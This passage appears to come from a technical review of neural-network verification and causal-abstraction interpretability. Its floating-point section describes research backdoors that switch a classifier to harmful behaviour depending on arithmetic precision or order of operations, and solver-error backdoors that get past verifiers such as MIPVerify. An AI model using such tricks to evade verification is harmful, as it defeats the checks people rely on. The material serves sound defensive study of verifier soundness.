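Some benchmarks also deliberately leave out easy queries, so their scores understate how often verification works on ordinary images. Results on six image classifiers that Kaulen trained to be provably robust are a better guide. With 1,000 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 test images, about 5 per cent. The rate was 14 per cent for one wide network, which classified 85 per cent of its test images correctly and was provably robust on 60 per cent.

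Network size alone is a poor measure of what a proof covers. The VGG-16 queries concern small changes to particular photographs, in some cases to a single pixel. These are local properties, which cover only inputs close to a chosen one. Global properties do not depend on a chosen input, but Singh and colleagues point out that such properties are hard to write down for images and text, where a single pixel or number has no clear meaning. One benchmark in the competition does test whether a safety condition holds over the whole range of states of a control system, using networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs.

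### Answers that nobody could check

On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. ACT may be better at these queries, or some of its proofs may be false. The results don't show which, because the competition accepts a "holds" answer unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, and none did. The benchmark's proposers had already removed most of the queries for which an attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools.

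According to *SoundnessBench*, Marabou reported proofs for every query on the same benchmark in 2023, but these turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. ACT also gave 10 wrong answers on other benchmarks in 2026, which is a reason for caution but does not show that its transformer proofs are wrong.

Another entrant, SobolBox, shows that the competition's scoring is a weak test of soundness. It samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and answers "holds" if none it finds violates the property. Its developer describes these answers as unsound, yet 204 of them counted as correct, and SobolBox gave only two wrong answers of any kind.

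Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules for counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that broke the input condition by a tiny amount, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. In 2026 the input had to satisfy the condition exactly. If the network's output violated the property only if a tolerance of 0.0001 was allowed, the tool still received points, but the counterexample could not be used against another tool's proof.

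### Dividing a network between two GPUs

Memory limits how large a network these tools can handle, because the coefficients of all the lines must fit on the GPU together with the weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques for training large models on many GPUs, but used only two GPUs in all their experiments.

The first technique divides both the weights and the coefficients across GPUs. The largest network tested had 4,096 inputs, one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, and over a billion weights. When computing local robustness bounds with each input allowed to change by at most 0.01, the technique reduced peak memory per GPU from 26.8 gigabytes to 13.5. However, errors have little chance to accumulate in a network with a single hidden layer. In deeper networks, the program uses intervals for some hidden neurons to avoid constant communication between the GPUs. On a six-layer digit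 classifier, this shifted the bounds by as much as 792. The bounds were still sound, but probably far too loose to prove anything useful.

The second technique stores half the weights on each GPU and reassembles one layer at a time. It gives exactly the same bounds as a single GPU, and it reduced peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks. It saved no memory during branch and bound, because the adjustable slopes then take up most of the memory. For a digit classifier, the weights needed 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that future work should divide the slopes across GPUs.

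### Real-number proofs and floating-point networks

Verifiers usually prove statements about a network that computes with real numbers, but deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds to a limited number of digits after each operation, so the order of operations can change the answer. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, so computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0. Subtracting first gives 1, and 64-bit arithmetic gives 1 in either order.

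*No Soundness in the Real World* uses this to build a backdoor. The value of a neuron that computes such a sum depends on the precision or the order of operations, and that value switches the rest of the network between normal and harmful behaviour. One altered digit classifier was 98.11 per cent accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent accurate in 32-bit. Another classifier's accuracy rose from 0.11 to 98.11 per cent on the same GPU when it processed 10 images at a time instead of 1.

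The experiment covered eight verifiers, including DeepPoly and versions of CROWN, in ten configurations. All ten missed the backdoor that depends on precision and the hardest of the three that depend on the order of operations. The order-dependent one did not activate in any environment tested, although some valid order would activate it. Many of these verifiers round their bounds outwards, which keeps their proofs sound for the real-number network but doesn't cover every order in which a deployed network might add.

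To solve this problem, the verifier has to follow the precision, rounding and order of operations of the deployed network. The proof then applies only to that deployment, which must also behave the same way on every run. *TAO* (2025) notes that removing such randomness reduces performance and takes engineering effort. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the worst order, which *No Soundness in the Real World* conjectures to be NP-hard. The competition also distributes its networks in the standard ONNX format, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that ONNX files leave out implementation details that a verifier would need. The few studies that do supply these details usually write the network as a C program, which turns the task into software verification.

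*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) studies this problem in three ordinary image classifiers that nobody had tampered with. The certifier it examines computes a single number L, which limits how fast the gap between the top two scores can shrink as the input changes, and certifies an image if the gap exceeds L times the allowed change. Murray found false certificates only when the allowed change was about two millionths or less. At the usual sizes of change, a search among real images found none.

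Murray then added a constant of a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and subtracted its effect in the output layer. The two changes cancel almost perfectly with real numbers but leave large rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. The classifier kept 98.33 per cent accuracy, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but the search refuted 24 of those certificates. The same change to a CIFAR-10 classifier led to 370 refuted certificates, 7.9 per cent of the total. So rounding seems to be a minor problem for ordinary networks of this kind but a serious one if an attacker can choose the weights.

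To account for rounding, Murray calculates how far it could move the outputs anywhere in the allowed region and requires that much extra margin. This takes milliseconds per image and loses few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where additional measurements before deployment recover most of those lost. GPUPoly, an older verifier that also accounts for rounding, lost most of its certificates on most of the same models. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the program that issues the certificates is unverified Python and handles only fully connected ReLU networks.

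In some networks, the order of addition does not affect the result. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi et al., 2026) writes the numbers in each layer as whole-number multiples of a power of two. If the absolute values of the terms entering each neuron add up to at most 2²⁴ of these units, 32-bit arithmetic computes every partial sum exactly. The backdoor neuron above fails this test because its total is 2²⁵ + 1. Using this condition, or in one case a bound on the rounding error, the paper proves 12 of 15 small networks exact on every input in a stated domain. But a language model wrote the weights of these networks directly, mostly as small integers and short binary fractions, which training does not normally produce. The guarantee also fails under hardware settings that reduce precision to gain speed.

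### Solver errors and software bugs

Rounding inside the verifier can cause false proofs too. MIPVerify, a verifier designed to be both sound and complete, translates the network into an optimisation problem for a general-purpose solver. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built a network with a backdoor that exploits numerical errors in such a solver. When *No Soundness in the Real World* repeated the attack, MIPVerify missed the backdoor, as did RefinePoly, which also uses such a solver, and MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound tool. DeepPoly and the 64-bit versions of CROWN detected it. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) also found inputs that exposed unsound results from two verifiers.

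One remedy is for the verifier to calculate with exact fractions. The certifier that Murray examined does this, but calculating L this way is too slow for larger networks. Murray's replacement uses 64-bit arithmetic and tracks its rounding error so that it never underestimates the quantities used to calculate L. It runs orders of magnitude faster.

*SoundnessBench* tests verifiers for bugs using 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples. Each network is trained to misclassify the planted inputs by a narrow margin and to resist attacks everywhere else, and the benchmark excludes any counterexample that a stronger attack could find. A verifier that reports a proof for a query with a planted counterexample must be wrong. The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, three of the best-known tools.

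The 2026 competition included a similar benchmark of 60 queries, some of them with planted counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and gave one wrong answer, its only one in the main track. PyRAT found only 7 but gave no wrong answers. Planted counterexamples can reveal bugs in a verifier but cannot show that it has none, and the networks that contain them are artificial.

Checkable proofs, like those that a version of Marabou produces, could expose a false result even when nobody has a counterexample. But *SoundnessBench* notes that existing methods for producing these proofs work only with particular verifiers, so the methods cannot check the results of most other tools. Ladner and colleagues list such proofs as a long-term requirement for the competition, but in 2026 a tool could still earn full points for a "holds" answer without one.

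## Matching a small network to an equality algorithm

Unlike a verifier's bounds, causal abstraction is meant to explain how a network computes its output. A standard small example is a network that takes four objects and should output true if (x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4), meaning that both pairs match or neither does. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, while (A, B, C, C) is false. Psychologists have long used this task, called hierarchical equality, to study reasoning about relations.

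In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a three-layer ReLU network on the task. They represented each object by a random vector, and the network reached 100 per cent accuracy on vectors it had not seen in training. They then compared it with three algorithms. The first computes both equalities and checks whether they agree. The second computes only the left equality, x1 = x2, and does everything else in a single final step. The third copies x1 and does everything else in the final step. All three give the right answer for every input, so only interventions can show which one resembles the network.

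### From states to interventions

A causal model consists of variables, a set of possible values for each, and a mechanism that computes each variable from the others. The algorithm that computes both equalities has four input variables, two intermediate variables and an output:

Y1 = [x1 = x2], Y2 = [x3 = x4], Z = [Y1 = Y2],

where the brackets stand for "true" or "false". An intervention replaces the mechanisms of chosen variables with constants. A network is also a causal model, with neurons as its variables.

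An abstraction map τ translates each complete state of the network, with a value for every neuron, into a complete state of the algorithm. It also determines which interventions match. Suppose an intervention i fixes some neurons. It matches an intervention ω(i) on the algorithm if τ turns the network states compatible with i into exactly the algorithm states compatible with ω(i). The algorithm A abstracts the network N if, for every matched pair,

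τ(N_i) = A_ω(i),

where the subscript marks the state that results from the intervention. In other words, it must make no difference whether one intervenes first or translates first.

This still allows τ to compute Y1 from a complicated combination of all the neurons, which would explain little. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) sets out two narrower notions. In a constructive abstraction, τ computes each variable of the algorithm from only that variable's own set of neurons. The sets do not overlap, and some neurons may belong to none of them. A distributed abstraction applies an invertible function to the activations in each layer, then assigns the new coordinates to variables in the same way. The alignment map consists of this function and the assignment.

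In practice, researchers intervene only with values that the network produces on some input. These are the interchange interventions of the first section. The inputs then determine how to translate the hidden activations. If an input makes Y1 true, the activations that stand for Y1 on that input must translate to "true". The abstraction would fail if two inputs produced the same activations for Y1 but different values of Y1.

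### An interchange intervention worked by hand

Let a triangle be the number 1, a square 2 and a pentagon 3. The first layer of a small network computes ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1), which add up to the distance p between the first two objects. Two more neurons do the same for the distance q between the last two. The later layers compute

s = |p − q| − 0.9(p + q),

and the network outputs "false" if s is positive and "true" otherwise. This is right for all inputs made of the three shapes. Let the first two neurons stand for Y1 and the other two for Y2.

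Suppose the base input is (triangle, triangle, triangle, square) and the source input is (square, triangle, triangle, triangle). The base has p = 0 and q = 1, so s = 0.1 and the output is "false". The source has p = 1 and q = 0, so its output is also "false". Copying the first two neurons from the source into the run on the base makes p and q both 1, so s = −1.8 and the output becomes "true". In the algorithm, the same swap sets Y1 to false while Y2 remains false, so the two agree and Z is true. The network and the algorithm both output "true", although neither input gives "true" on an ordinary run.

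With this source, the swap would also give "true" if the two neurons stood for a copy of x1, because the input would effectively become (square, triangle, triangle, square). The source (square, square, triangle, triangle) separates the two hypotheses, because copying x1 from it still gives "true", while copying Y1 gives "false". In the network, the swap leaves p at 0 and s at 0.1, so the output is "false", as expected if the neurons stand for Y1.

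Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built a similar network by hand and checked every interchange intervention. Three shapes in four positions give 81 inputs, so there are 81² = 6,561 ways to swap one variable and 81³ = 531,441 ways to swap both using separate source inputs. The network is small enough to test every case, which amounts to a proof.

### Distributed alignment search

A trained network rarely keeps each variable in its own neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that computes "x1 and x2" from inputs of 0 or 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

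h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2 and h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2.

The network outputs "true" if h1 + h2 exceeds 1.8. Suppose h1 stands for x1. The base input (0, 1) has h2 = 0.94, and the source input (1, 1) has h1 = 0.60. Swapping in the source's h1 gives a total of 1.54, so the network outputs "false" where the algorithm outputs "true". But if the experimenter first rotates the activations back by 20 degrees, swaps the first coordinate and then undoes the rotation, the total is 1.88 and the output is "true". The algorithm abstracts the network, but its variables don't correspond to individual neurons.

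Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds such a rotation by training. The experimenter chooses a layer and the number of dimensions k that each variable may occupy. For one variable, let R be a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular and have length 1. If h_b and h_s are the layer's activations on the base and the source, the patched activations are

h = h_b + R(Rᵀh_s − Rᵀh_b).

This replaces the part of h_b that lies in the chosen subspace and leaves the rest unchanged. The experimenter runs the algorithm with the matching swap to get a target answer, continues the network's forward pass from h, and adjusts R by gradient descent to make the target more likely. The network's weights stay fixed. Finally, the experimenter measures interchange-intervention accuracy, preferably on input pairs not used to train R.

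Geiger, Wu and colleagues reported these scores for a network with 16 neurons per layer and 8 dimensions per variable. They balanced the correct answers, so guessing would score about 0.50. For comparison, the last column gives the best result from a direct search over groups of neighbouring neurons.

| Algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Neuron groups, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
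| Left equality | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Copy of first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The network seems to compute both equalities by the first layer and store them across many neurons. By the third layer it has presumably combined them into an answer, so a swap can no longer change one without the other. But these results are the best of three training runs, scored on the data used to train the rotation. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on held-out pairs and found the same pattern with rotations, including the sharp drop at the third layer.

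Removing Y2 from the algorithm that computes both equalities gives the algorithm that computes only the left equality. If the first exactly abstracts a network, the second must too. The subspace for Y1 that helped the first algorithm score 1.00 should therefore have scored close to 1.00 for the second. DAS reached only 0.90, so the shortfall comes from its search rather than from the network. With 32 neurons per layer and 16 dimensions per variable, both algorithms scored 0.99.

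Geiger, Wu and colleagues also checked whether the subspace for the left equality merely stored the objects. They trained a second rotation inside it to find a copy of x1, and this rotation scored no better than chance. They concluded that the network represents equality itself. That is plausible for this subspace, but Sutter and colleagues found signs that the hidden activations do encode x1, even though every alignment map they tried for it scored about 50 per cent. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) warns more generally that a search may fail to find an alignment that exists.

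### What scores of 100 and 90 per cent mean

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that if the average covers every combination of inputs, a perfect score for all variables means that every interchange intervention has the same effect on the network and the algorithm. The hand-built network meets this standard. The trained network's inputs are vectors of real numbers, so researchers can test only a sample. Geiger, Wu and colleagues set aside 19,200 test examples. If these were independent draws and an alignment passed all of them, one could be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than about 1 in 6,400 examples drawn the same way.

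The restriction "of the same kind" matters because the output scores of a ReLU network change gradually with its inputs. If the network correctly treats two identical vectors as equal, it will normally still do so when one of them changes by a tiny amount, but the algorithm counts the changed pair as unequal. Random sampling almost never produces such a pair, because two different objects get unrelated vectors. A score of 100 per cent is therefore compatible with errors that a verifier would find by searching all the allowed inputs.

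A score of 90 per cent is harder to interpret. The alignment might be right for 90 per cent of the pairs and wrong for the rest, or it might work on 80 per cent and do no better than guessing on the other 20 per cent, which also gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The failures might be scattered or all involve one type of input. As the left equality shows, a better alignment might also exist. Still, on these pairs, this alignment predicts the effect of a swap much better than guessing or than an alignment that scores 60 per cent.

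Neither score shows that the algorithm is the only one that fits. A score also depends on which alignment maps the search may use. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm can be aligned with any network that solves the task if the search may use any invertible map. A result for rotations therefore relies on the assumption that the network stores its variables in linear subspaces.

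The theory treats imperfect matches as approximate abstractions. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define these by three choices: a measure of how closely two states agree, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that summarises the results. Interchange-intervention accuracy uses the mean, while worst-case measures use the largest error, and the two can give very different results. For the network M in the first section, which has a rare corner where the inputs sum to more than 1.9, the algorithm's average error over random sources is about 0.0017, but its largest error is 1. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues suggest that safety may require a perfectly faithful interpretation on some kinds of input but not on others.

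### From equality to arithmetic in Llama

Researchers first applied DAS to language models in 2023. Geiger, Wu and colleagues studied BERT, an early language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. A variable that records whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal", got a perfect score. But a second rotation split its subspace almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. BERT had apparently stored both words there without yet working out how they were related, so the variable was wrong despite its perfect score. *Interpretability at Scale* then had the search learn the size of the subspace too, and found two true-or-false variables in Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, on a simple numerical problem.

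*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) used DAS to study how Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Llama keeps a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token (a word or part of a word), and every layer updates these vectors. One part of each layer moves information between tokens, and another, a small feedforward network called an MLP, processes each vector separately.

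The researchers looked for three variables at the last token of the question: the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. In one intervention, the base is "two months after April" and the source is "six months after October". Replacing only the base's starting month with the source's should make the model output December, two months after October. They trained separate subspaces for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition, with at most 8 or 16 dimensions each.

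The results were similar for all the calendar and clock questions. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting point or the number to add succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Just after it, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 points, while accuracy for the answer reached 100 per cent. This is strong evidence that the model combines the two inputs in that MLP. The scores may be slightly too high, because Feucht and colleagues reported the subspace size that did best on the test data.

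The scores are consistent with more than one computation at that point. The model might work directly on a 12-month cycle, a natural guess because Llama represents months in a circle. Or it might add 6 and 8 to get 14 and only later convert 14 to February. A subspace that held 14 would pass the test for "answer month" as well as one that held "February", since later layers would convert either into the right output.

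To tell these apart, Feucht and colleagues moved activations between different tasks. They copied the answer from "6+8=" into questions about months, which should produce February if the model uses ordinary sums. For months, this worked about as often as the model normally answers correctly, and for all three kinds of question it worked at least 40 per cent of the time. They then copied activations from "six months after August" into addition problems, and the model tended to output 14 rather than 2. It gave the expected sum in over 60 per cent of cases, counting those where it mistakenly output 114. Sums of 9 and 21, which both lead to September, produced different numbers.

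The swaps also helped explain some of Llama's mistakes. When it answered a month question incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", copying the activations into an addition problem produced the correct sum in 63 per cent of interventions. In those cases the model had apparently added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of that MLP's neurons. Accuracy on addition fell from 95 to 24 per cent when they set these neurons to zero, but only to 86 per cent when they set all the others in the MLP to zero, with most of the new errors on sums of two large numbers. The evidence for ordinary addition is good, but it concerns one model and one type of question, and the study does not explain how the model turns 14 into February. Success rates of 40 to 60 per cent for swaps between tasks fall well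 short of an exact abstraction.

### Learning an alignment from the model's own answers

DAS needs an algorithm to supply the target answer for every swap, so the investigator has to write one before studying the model. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, point out that interchange-intervention accuracy uses only the algorithm's output, not its internal steps. Their method, PSI, replaces the algorithm with a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change the answer.

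In one example, the base question asks what colour coconuts are and labels its four options X, C, P and A. The second option is correct, while in the source question the fourth is correct. If a subspace encodes the position of the chosen option, replacing its value on the base question with its value on the source question should change the answer from C to A. PSI trains a linear subspace so that this swap gives the four positions in the base question the same probabilities the model gave them on the source question, so training doesn't require the correct answers.

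PSI performed about as well as DAS on a standard benchmark when given the same data and amount of training, but it did better on questions that the model gets wrong. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces on 2,241 school science questions, of which Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, answered about 80 per cent correctly. On 111 test pairs where the model had answered the source question wrongly, the swap transferred that wrong answer 85.9 per cent of the time with PSI and 72.1 per cent with a subspace trained on correct answers. Training on correct answers can therefore be unsuitable, because an explanation of the model has to cover its errors too.

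PSI still requires understanding the task. To study the carry in two-digit addition, for instance, the investigator must list the sums with and without the carry, which requires solving the problem first. The list may also be hard to write for more abstract variables. Because PSI specifies only how one variable should affect the answer, a high score reveals less about the steps of the computation than a match with a full algorithm does. Muratore and Mathis add that several subspaces may pass the same test, and that a subspace may change the output through a pathway unrelated to the variable it should represent.

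They also tested whether a subspace still works when the question format changes. With lowercase letters as option labels, swaps of the position succeeded every time with both PSI and DAS. When the base question used digits as labels and the source kept its original letters, the swaps succeeded in only 45 to 49 per cent of cases, although the model answered 95 per cent of the digit-labelled questions correctly.

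## Alignments that succeed on networks that do not run the algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, not only a rotation, then a network that solves a task can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm for that task, whether or not the network runs that algorithm.

### Why an unrestricted map fits any algorithm

The algorithm must give the right answer on every input, and the proof makes five assumptions:

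1. The possible inputs form a list, although the list may never end. This is true of texts and digital images, but not of vectors of real numbers.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer. This is almost certain for a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, if its weights are random real numbers.
3. For every layer and every possible answer, some setting of the activations makes the network give that answer outright, without a tie.
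4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable can have its own neuron, in an order that respects the algorithm's steps, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
5. The network solves the task on every input.

A network that computes "x1 and x2" for inputs of 0 or 1 illustrates the proof. Its inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are numbered 1 to 4, in that order. The alignment map sends the activations on input i to the pair (i, i). Each coordinate therefore identifies the input, which is enough to determine the value of any variable in any algorithm. The first coordinate represents the algorithm's variable, and the second is spare.

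Swapping the variable from input 4 into a run on input 2 gives the pair (4, 2), which no ordinary run produces. The map has to turn this pair back into activations before the network can continue. Nothing so far determines which activations it must return, so we can choose ones that produce the answer we want.

Suppose the algorithm computes V = x1 and outputs "V and x2". After the swap, V and x2 are both 1, so the algorithm outputs "true", and we map (4, 2) to activations that make the network output "true". A less natural algorithm computes V = [x1 ≠ x2], then outputs "false" if V is true and x1 otherwise. After the same swap, V is false and x1 is 0, so this algorithm outputs "false", and we map (4, 2) to activations that make the network output "false". The other eleven mixed pairs work the same way. Both algorithms align perfectly with the same network because each one's map contains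 a table of the answers it needs.

The general proof has to show that there are always enough activations to fill the table. The inputs are countable, so the mixed vectors that swaps can create are countable too. A network's output scores change continuously, so any activation vector that gives an answer without a tie sits inside a small ball of vectors that give the same answer, and this ball contains uncountably many points. The proof can therefore assign each mixed vector its own unused activation vector, which keeps the map invertible. If the algorithm has variables in several layers, the proof repeats this construction layer by layer, and the spare coordinates preserve the information that later variables need.

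Building such a map requires knowing the network's activations on every input and the algorithm's answer to every swap. Sutter, Minder and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. They point out that the theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data, or that a learned map would work on new inputs. If learned maps never worked on new inputs, the theorem would matter little in practice, because researchers normally score an alignment on swaps held out from training.

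### Random networks that pass the test

The experiments replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network, a flexible map that is easy to invert, and trained it in the usual way. On the first task, hierarchical equality, scores had dropped sharply in the third layer with rotations. With the reversible network, both equality algorithms scored close to 100 per cent in every layer.

The map also worked on a network with random weights, where the algorithm that computes both equalities scored over 80 per cent on swaps held out from training. Guessing would score about 50 per cent. The network had learned nothing about equality, so the map must have learned much of the task itself.

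The algorithm that copies the first object still scored only about 50 per cent, apparently because the map was too small. The map could memorise 1,000 training swaps, scoring over 99 per cent on them, but with 1.28 million it could not exceed 55 per cent even on the training data. No two of 1.28 million sampled inputs produced identical activations, so the activations still contained the information about the first object. But some activations were less than a thousandth of a unit apart, which makes them hard for a map to separate.

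The most damaging result comes from networks trained to follow a known algorithm. The task was to decide whether x3 = x4 and at least one of x1 = x2 and x5 = x6 holds. One algorithm computes "x1 = x2 and x3 = x4" and "x3 = x4 and x5 = x6", then checks whether either is true. A second computes "x3 = x4" and "x1 = x2 or x5 = x6", then checks whether both are true. Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained one network to follow each algorithm in its second layer. With rotations, the right algorithm scored about 100 per cent in that layer, and the wrong one scored about 75 per cent on one network and 65 per cent on the other. With the flexible map, both algorithms scored almost perfectly on both networks, so the test could no longer identify which algorithm each network had been trained to follow.

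They then tested Pythia, a family of open language models released with snapshots from training. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and it outputs the other name. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learn this task. Yet the flexible map reached 100 per cent on untrained models of all four sizes, the smallest with 31 million parameters. It did somewhat worse on the two smaller models after training.

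The theorem does not cover these untrained models, because it assumes that the network solves the task. No map can make the algorithm an exact abstraction of a model that fails the task, because replacing a sentence's activations with its own leaves the model's usual answer unchanged, right or wrong. An alignment can score 100 per cent on such a model only because the test swaps activations between different sentences. Researchers can guard against this by comparing the score with the model's own accuracy. If the score is higher, the alignment is probably producing some of the answers itself. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model.

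The test sentences were new, but the names in them also appeared in training. When training and testing used different names, the flexible map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, it still worked perfectly, and a linear map worked reasonably well. The point about generalisation therefore accounts for the result on untrained language models, at least for the one tested this way, but not for the other two results. The small random network scored over 80 per cent on vectors that were not used to train the map, and so did the wrong algorithms on networks whose real algorithm is known. A stricter test, with inputs of a new kind, might separate those cases as well, but the paper does not report one.

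### Restricting the map

Sutter, Minder and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss information that a network stores in another form, but if they allow flexible maps, a high score may reflect the map rather than the network. Researchers have no agreed way to decide how flexible the map should be.

A similar dilemma arose earlier with probing, which trains a small classifier to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn to compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the network. Researchers proposed several remedies, such as measuring how well a probe can memorise random labels, but never settled on one.

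One reply is to keep the restriction to linear maps and defend it as a claim about how networks store information. The Pythia experiments offer some support. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while the most flexible map scored almost 100 per cent throughout. Sutter, Minder and colleagues say this inclines them towards linear representations, but they cannot formalise the intuition. They also cite evidence that some networks store some variables non-linearly. They advise restricting the map to linear functions where there is reason to expect linear storage, and otherwise weighing accuracy against complexity.

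Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect the problem to the much older philosophical question of what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out a computation. Early answers required only some mapping from the states of the system to the states of the computation. "Triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this was too lax, since a sufficiently contrived mapping would let almost anything count as a computer. David Chalmers proposed a stricter standard, in which the parts of the system must stand in the same causal relations as the parts of the computation.

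Geiger, Harding and Icard use causal abstraction to make this standard precise, and they recognise that it leaves open which mappings to allow. They note that a looser rule for mappings may also allow too many claims about what a system represents. They argue that such questions are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction.

This is a good reply to the charge that causal abstraction is empty. A claim that a network runs an algorithm under a rotation can be false, and in the networks with a known algorithm, rotations did favour the right one. But every such claim then depends on an assumption about storage, which the score does not test. The reply also assumes that linear maps are safe, and later work found that they can mislead too.

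### A gender neuron that appears to control the verb

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment. A language model completes "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". The experiment adds one neuron that records the gender of the subject, −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine. This neuron has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one. Yet a rotation can make gender appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

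Let g be the value of the gender neuron, and let n be the activation along the direction that controls the verb, which is plural when n is positive. "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" are both singular, so suppose n = −0.5 for both. The first then has (g, n) = (−1, −0.5) and the second has (1, −0.5). Swapping only g or only n between them does not change the output, because no later neuron takes g as input and n is the same in both.

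We now swap the coordinate at 45 degrees between g and n, (g + n)/√2. The two sentences differ by √2 along this line, so the swap adds 1 to both g and n in the man's activations, which gives (0, 0.5). Since n is now positive, the model continues with "are". The difference in gender has changed the number coordinate, although the model never connects the two. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature.

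A rotation reads and writes along the same line. If the directions for n and g are perpendicular and the sentences differ only in g, a swap can therefore change n by at most half the difference in g. With genders at −0.4 and +0.4, n would rise from −0.5 to at most −0.1, and the verb would stay singular. A general linear map can read along one line and write along another, so it can change n by λ times the difference in g, for any λ.

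The factor λ must be large enough that a swap between genders changes the verb, but small enough that a swap within one gender does not. Suppose sentences of different genders differ by at least 0.8 in g, and those of the same gender by at most 0.1. Changing the verb requires a shift of more than 0.5, so λ must exceed 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and keeping it unchanged requires a shift of less than 0.5, so λ must be below 0.5/0.1 = 5. Any λ between these bounds works.

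The paper's main theorem generalises this. It assumes that one direction separates the inputs into two groups, that another steers the output, and that the groups are tight enough, relative to the distance between them, for a suitable factor to exist. An invertible linear map can then align the network with an algorithm in which the groups determine the output. A similar theorem for rotations requires the groups to be further apart.

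However, the theorem omits a necessary condition that the network must already give the algorithm's answers on ordinary inputs, as in the theorem about unrestricted maps. The supposed algorithm outputs "are" whenever the subject is feminine, but the model completes "The woman next to the counter" with "is". Swapping that sentence with itself leaves the output as "is", so no map can make the match exact. The experiment on verbs avoids this problem by measuring how a swap changes the model's preference, and by treating no change as the correct result when both subjects have the same gender.

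### Verbs, sums and reviews

The experiments used a map with only slightly more freedom than a rotation. It rotates the activations, applies an invertible linear function to two of the new coordinates, and swaps one of the results. For the verb task, Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained the map on 400 pairs of sentences with singular subjects and tested it on 50 others. The score was the natural logarithm of the factor by which a swap raised the odds of the intended verb form.

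In a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, gender could steer the verb in many layers, and more strongly with the new map than with a rotation. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best layer scored 2.83 with the new map, a 17-fold increase in the odds, and 2.03 with a rotation, an 8-fold increase. In GPT-2 Medium, the rotation did slightly better, 2.53 against 2.46, so the new map's extra freedom was not necessary. For comparison, a map trained on the genuine link between a subject's number and its verb scored 4.3 in the Pythia model, a 74-fold increase.

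A false feature is more dangerous when it is plausible, unlike the idea that an English speaker or a good language model chooses "is" or "are" by gender. In two-digit addition, a natural hypothesis is that the model computes a carry, which is 1 when the last digits add up to more than 9 and 0 otherwise, and then adds it to the tens. If so, replacing the carry in "27 and 64", which is 1, with the carry from "18 and 11", which is 0, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

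Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99 per cent of these sums right, but earlier work had found no rotation that isolates a carry. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained their map on 34,400 pairs of sums, and interventions through it changed the answers as the hypothesis predicts. A researcher could easily have concluded that a slightly more flexible map had found the carry.

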